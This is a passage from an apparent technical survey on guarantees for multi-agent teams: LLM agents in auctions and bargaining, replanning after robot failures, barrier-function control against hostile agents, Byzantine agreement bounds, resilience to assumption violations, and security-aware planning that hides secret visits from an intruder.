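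Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's incentive guarantee doesn't automatically transfer to language-model agents. The inexact bids are weaker evidence against equilibrium than their conclusion suggests. If the rivals bid their true values of 65 and 40, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so a bid of 75 is as good as a bid of 90. Inexact bids would matter against higher rival bids, since a bid of 75 would lose to one of 80, and a bid of 100 could win at a price of 95, more than the item is worth to the bidder.

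In a bargaining task, two agents divided two goods that they valued differently. The total value would be 400 if each agent got the good it preferred, and 300 if they split both goods equally. Agents that negotiated freely achieved about 75 per cent of the maximum when they reached a deal, close to the value of an equal split. A fixed message format with automatic checks raised this share to 78 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 83 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

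Designers therefore also need to test whether agents behave as the equilibrium predicts, separately for each model and each kind of partner. Replacing the model behind an agent can change how it responds to the same payments. Rules that let every agent secure its goal alone, like the gatekeeper's lapsing turns, depend less on predicting what the others will do. But they still require each agent to pursue its own goal competently, and they don't protect against an agent that will accept a worse outcome for itself in order to harm others.

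## Faulty and adversarial agents

Payments and penalties work only on an agent that wants the money and can act to earn it. A cart with a flat battery cannot respond to them, and a cart whose operator wants to stop all traffic will ignore them. How much of a guarantee survives depends on what such an agent can still do. This table runs from the weakest threat to the strongest:

| What the agent does | What still holds | What the designer must add |
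|---|---|---|
| Stops, and the others know it | Safety, and progress on the other agents' tasks | Agents that can take over its tasks |
| Stops silently | Safety that relies on sensors instead of a schedule | Regular signals, with a limit on how late they can be |
| Moves against the team | Rules that are safe whatever that agent does | Wider margins or physical barriers |
| Sends false or conflicting reports | Rules that use only an agent's own sensors | More controllers, or signatures |

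### Failures that everyone knows about

*Resilient Temporal Logic Planning in the Presence of Robot Failures* (Kalluraya, Pappas and Kantaros, 2023) describes how to plan for a team of robots that have different skills and share one LTL mission. A robot may lose a skill or stop working altogether at any time. Every robot monitors its own health and can communicate with all the others, so the whole team learns of each failure.

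In one of their examples, robot 2 is due to photograph a site when its camera fails. Robots 1, 4 and 5 also have cameras, but the mission bars robots 1 and 4 from that site. Robot 5 may go there, but it is scheduled to take a temperature reading elsewhere at the same time. Robot 4 is idle and has a temperature sensor, so it takes over the reading and robot 5 takes the photograph.

The planner finds such chains of handovers in four steps:

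1. In the mission's Büchi automaton, list the transitions that the team might still use and that involve the failed task.
2. For each transition, search outwards from the failed robot to robots that could do its task, then to robots that could do theirs, until the search reaches a robot that is free. Skip any handover that would break another part of the formula.
3. Use the shortest chain. If there is none, mark the task as impossible in that transition.
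4. Replan only the affected stretches of the team's paths. If that fails, replan everything.

The search finds a chain whenever one exists, and the shortest chain changes the fewest assignments. Any plan from step 4 satisfies the revised mission. But a valid chain doesn't guarantee that a plan exists, because the search checks the robots' skills and not, for example, whether a wall blocks the way.

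In a test with 24 robots, eight failed completely at the same time. Reassigning their tasks took 0.004 seconds, and finding new paths took 17 seconds. Early failures are harder to repair because more of the mission lies ahead. In another test, two of seven drones failed early, and the planner took 2.28 seconds to repair 892 transitions. A third drone failed near the end, and the planner repaired the only affected transition in about a millisecond.

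If too few robots are left, this planner can only report that the mission is infeasible. *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures* (Kalluraya, Zhou and Kantaros, 2024) lets the designer attach a penalty to each task, and its planner drops the tasks that matter least. Prohibitions have an infinite penalty, so the planner never breaks them.

For example, robot 1 must hold down a button that keeps a trapdoor open while robot 2 lifts out an object and robot 3 photographs it. The penalties for skipping these tasks are 30, 50 and 15, respectively. Robot 2's gripper then fails. Robot 4 has a gripper but may not enter that space, so robot 3 retrieves the object and the team gives up the photograph, for a penalty of 15.

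The planner treats an abandoned task as if someone had done it, which can produce an absurd plan. In one of the paper's cases, the button task has the lowest penalty, so Robot 1 leaves the button to take the photograph, although releasing the button closes the trapdoor. The designer therefore has to set the penalties so that the planner never drops a task that the others physically depend on.

In tests with 24 robots, the penalty depended on how many failed and when:

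| Robots that failed | Early failure | Failure at step 23 | Failure at step 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 41 | 13 | 8 |
| 20 | 221 | 172 | 124 |
| 22 | 243 | 220 | 165 |

This team could lose half its robots and still complete the mission, but only because the survivors had the right skills.

Kalluraya and colleagues prove that, for a given reassignment, the new plan has the lowest possible total penalty if no task requires continuous effort, such as keeping a radio relay switched on. Their proof that no other reassignment would do better requires further conditions, which they checked experimentally in their test missions.

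The penalty score can undercount missed tasks in endless missions because it covers the plan only up to the end of one round of its repeating part. If the team drops a patrol from that part, the score counts one miss, although the team misses the patrol in every round.

### Silent failures

Suppose cart B stops in cell 3 and sends no warning. As with slipping wheels, the eight-step timetable doesn't prevent a crash, but a rule that lets cart A enter only when its sensors show an empty passage still does.

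Progress is harder to protect, because a stopped cart looks the same as a slow one. One remedy is for each cart to send a regular signal. If cart B sends one every five steps and messages take at most two steps to arrive, then cart B has failed if its next signal hasn't arrived seven steps after it sent the previous one. This depends on the two-step limit. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one process may stop.

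Silence can also mean that the radio has broken while the cart keeps moving, so cart A can't safely conclude from silence that the passage is empty. Another robot can still safely take over a photography task after a period of silence, since a second photograph does no harm.

### Agents that move against the team

To protect a team from a hostile agent, the designer treats that agent as part of the environment. The requirement must hold whatever the agent does within its physical limits. This can remove many of the other agents' permitted actions. For example, cart A's right of way relied on cart B's filter, so if cart B is hostile, cart A can only wait, even if cart B never enters. A locked gate can restore some of these actions because it limits what cart B can physically do.

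For continuous motion, a control barrier function makes this cost measurable. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. As *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (2023) sets out, a controller may use any input for which

ḣ + γh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

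Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, extend this to teams with hostile members. Each agent contributes a term to ḣ. The normal agents must choose inputs that satisfy

(their own terms) + (the lowest possible sum of the hostile agents' terms) ≥ −γh.

A linear program finds the worst-case value of each hostile agent's term in the safety condition. The condition then accounts for anything that agent could do, so it also protects the team from faults such as a stuck throttle.

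Suppose the carts face each other, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each drive at up to 3 m/s. Let h be the gap minus 1 metre, and let γ be 0.5 per second. The carts' combined closing speed may then be at most 0.5h. If cart B is hostile, cart A has to assume that B is approaching at 3 m/s:

| Gap | h | Cart A's top speed if B is sure to wait | Cart A's top speed if B is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
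| 13 m | 12 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 9 m | 8 m | 3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 7 m | 6 m | 3 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | must reverse at 2 m/s or more |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | must reverse at 3 m/s |

Cart A can always meet this condition only if it can reverse as fast as cart B can advance and has unlimited room behind it. More generally, wherever the margin reaches zero, the normal agents must be able to fully offset the most harmful actions the hostile agents can take. If they are too slow to do so, no choice of γ will help.

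Real controllers also measure the state only at intervals and hold their inputs constant in between. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) adds a margin δ, proportional to the interval, to the right-hand side of the condition. In the example, the gap can shrink by 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 metres in a 0.2-second interval, so δ is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 m/s. With a gap of 9 metres and a hostile cart B, this margin lowers cart A's top speed from 1 to 0.4 m/s. The paper also replaces h with a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues must all be at least zero, which can express more kinds of safety requirement.

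In both papers, every agent receives the whole team's state at each measurement. Usevitch and Panagou also assume that the normal agents already know which agents are hostile. If any one agent might be hostile, every agent has to guard against all the others, and the two waiting carts must again use the cautious filter, under which neither may enter.

### Agents that lie

Suppose several controllers must agree on which cart holds the passage. Controller 1 announces the holder, the controllers compare the messages they received, and each sends its vote to the gates. A gate opens for its cart only after two votes, so a single controller sending false votes cannot open it.

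The controllers need a protocol with two properties. All honest controllers must choose the same holder, and if controller 1 is honest, they must choose the one it announced. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that without signatures, n controllers can tolerate f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three controllers therefore cannot tolerate one liar. Consider three situations:

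| Liar | Controller 1 announces | Controller 2 hears | Controller 3 hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A to both | A from 1; "1 told me B" from 3 | A from 1; "1 told me A" from 2 |
| 2 | B to both | B from 1; "1 told me B" from 3 | B from 1; "1 told me A" from 2 |
| 1 | A to 2, B to 3 | A from 1; "1 told me B" from 3 | B from 1; "1 told me A" from 2 |

When controller 3 is the liar, controller 2 must choose A because controller 1 is honest. Controller 2 receives the same messages when controller 1 is the liar, so it must choose A then too. By the same reasoning, controller 3 must choose B when controller 1 is the liar. Controller 1 can then send each gate the second vote it needs, so both gates open and the carts can meet in the passage. More rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep sending what an honest controller would send in the other situation.

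Three controllers can still keep the carts safe if controllers 2 and 3 vote only when all the messages they have received agree, because the two gates then never open together. But a single lying controller can keep both gates shut forever, so liveness is not guaranteed.

With four controllers, controllers 2, 3 and 4 tell each other what controller 1 announced, and each chooses the majority of its three values. If controller 1 lies and announces A to controllers 2 and 4 but B to controller 3, all three have two As and one B, so they choose A. If controller 4 lies instead, controllers 2 and 3 each have two honest copies of the announcement, which outvote the false one. Two liars require seven controllers and three rounds of messages, counting the announcement. The protocol assumes that every message arrives on time and that receivers know who sent it, whereas the earlier results about radios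 concerned honest carts whose messages could get lost.

Signatures remove the bound, so three controllers are enough to tolerate one liar. If controller 3 cannot forge controller 1's signature, it cannot falsely claim that controller 1 announced B. If controller 1 signs two different announcements, controllers 2 and 3 can compare them, see that it lied, and keep the gates shut until another controller makes an announcement. Each announcement also needs a round number, or a liar could reuse an old announcement with a valid signature.

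Neither protocol guarantees that an announcement is true. If controller 1 tells everyone that the passage is empty while a cart is inside, the honest controllers will all accept the false announcement. To prevent this, each of the four controllers can use its own sensor and announce its reading through the protocol. All the honest controllers then have the same four readings, at most one of which comes from a dishonest controller, and can follow the majority.

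### When an assumption fails

Even without hostile agents, the environment can break an assumption, which makes a GR(1) specification vacuously true. Suppose one assumption is that cart B never rolls forward while it waits. If cart B's brake slips once, the assumption is false for the whole trace, so a controller that then drove cart A into cart B would still satisfy the specification. Synthesis need not rule out such a controller, and the strategy may contain no instructions for a state that the assumption excluded.

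Ehlers and Topcu (2014), in *Resilience to Intermittent Assumption Violations in Reactive Synthesis*, look for strategies that meet the system's requirements despite up to k violations of its safety assumptions, as long as the system then has enough time to recover before more occur. The system must therefore stay in states where it can tolerate one violation and still absorb k − 1 more, and it must work its way back to them after each violation.

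For the carts, the designer can move cart B's waiting point k cells back from the passage. Each slip takes cart B one cell closer, so k slips still leave it outside. When cart A has finished, cart B crosses and goes round its loop back to the waiting point, where it can again slip k times without entering the passage. This adds k steps to each round. Without a limit on the number of slips, cart A could never safely enter. Such a limit is a better assumption for random faults than for malice, because a hostile operator could release the brake k + 1 times during a single crossing.

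Later work grades violations instead of counting them. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2016) distinguishes five degrees to which "always p" can hold: at every step, from some step on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. In this logic, an implication is fully true only if the requirement holds to at least the same degree as the assumption. For example, if cart B slips only finitely often, the requirement must hold from some step on.

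This works well if the system can repair the damage, for example if a robot can clear a blocked doorway. It is less helpful for crashes, which are permanent in the carts' model. There, "from some step on, the carts have not crashed" means that they never crash, and no finite number of extra cells can guarantee this when cart B may slip any finite number of times.

### An adversary that only watches

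Some adversaries never interfere and only want information. Mitsos, Dimarogonas and Liu (2026), in *Security-Aware Planning and Control of Multi-Agent Systems with LTL Tasks*, plan for a team that must complete an LTL task without revealing its visits to secret places. The intruder knows how each agent can move, but its sensors cannot tell some places apart. The team can meet either or both of two conditions:

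- **Hiding the visit.** Some other possible run, called the copy, looks the same to the intruder, and whenever an agent is in a secret place in the real run, that agent is somewhere non-secret in the copy.
- **Hiding the visitor.** Whenever an agent is in a secret place, at least one other agent looks the same to the intruder.

To meet the first condition, the planner pairs each real state with a copy state that looks the same, and deletes every pair in which some agent is in a secret place in both states. To meet the second, it deletes every state in which an agent in a secret place has no lookalike. It then runs ordinary LTL synthesis on what is left.

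In the case study, two drones share seven regions, and the intruder can tell only whether each drone is in the north or the south. Drone 1 must keep collecting data in a secret southern region. Each time it does, drone 2 flies to another southern region, so the intruder can't tell which drone made the visit. The search has at most 7⁴ = 2,401 states for each state of the task's automaton. The bound for an earlier method, which hides more, is 14¹⁰, or about 290 billion.

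The first condition provides less secrecy than its name suggests. The copy may include secret visits at other times, so the intruder may be able to work out that a visit took place, though not when. The copy also doesn't have to complete the task, so an intruder who knows that drone 1 must keep collecting data could rule out any copy in which the drone doesn't do so.

Hiding the drones' positions from an intruder also conflicts with the other agents' need to know them. To the intruder, drone 1 might be in the secret region or in the same region as drone 2. A collision filter with the same sensors would have to allow for both possibilities, and might stop drone 2 from moving. Mitsos and colleagues avoid this problem by planning both drones' movements centrally. Separate filters would need a private channel to share the drones' positions. Like the intruder, a coordinator without access to that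 channel could not tell which drone had entered a forbidden region.
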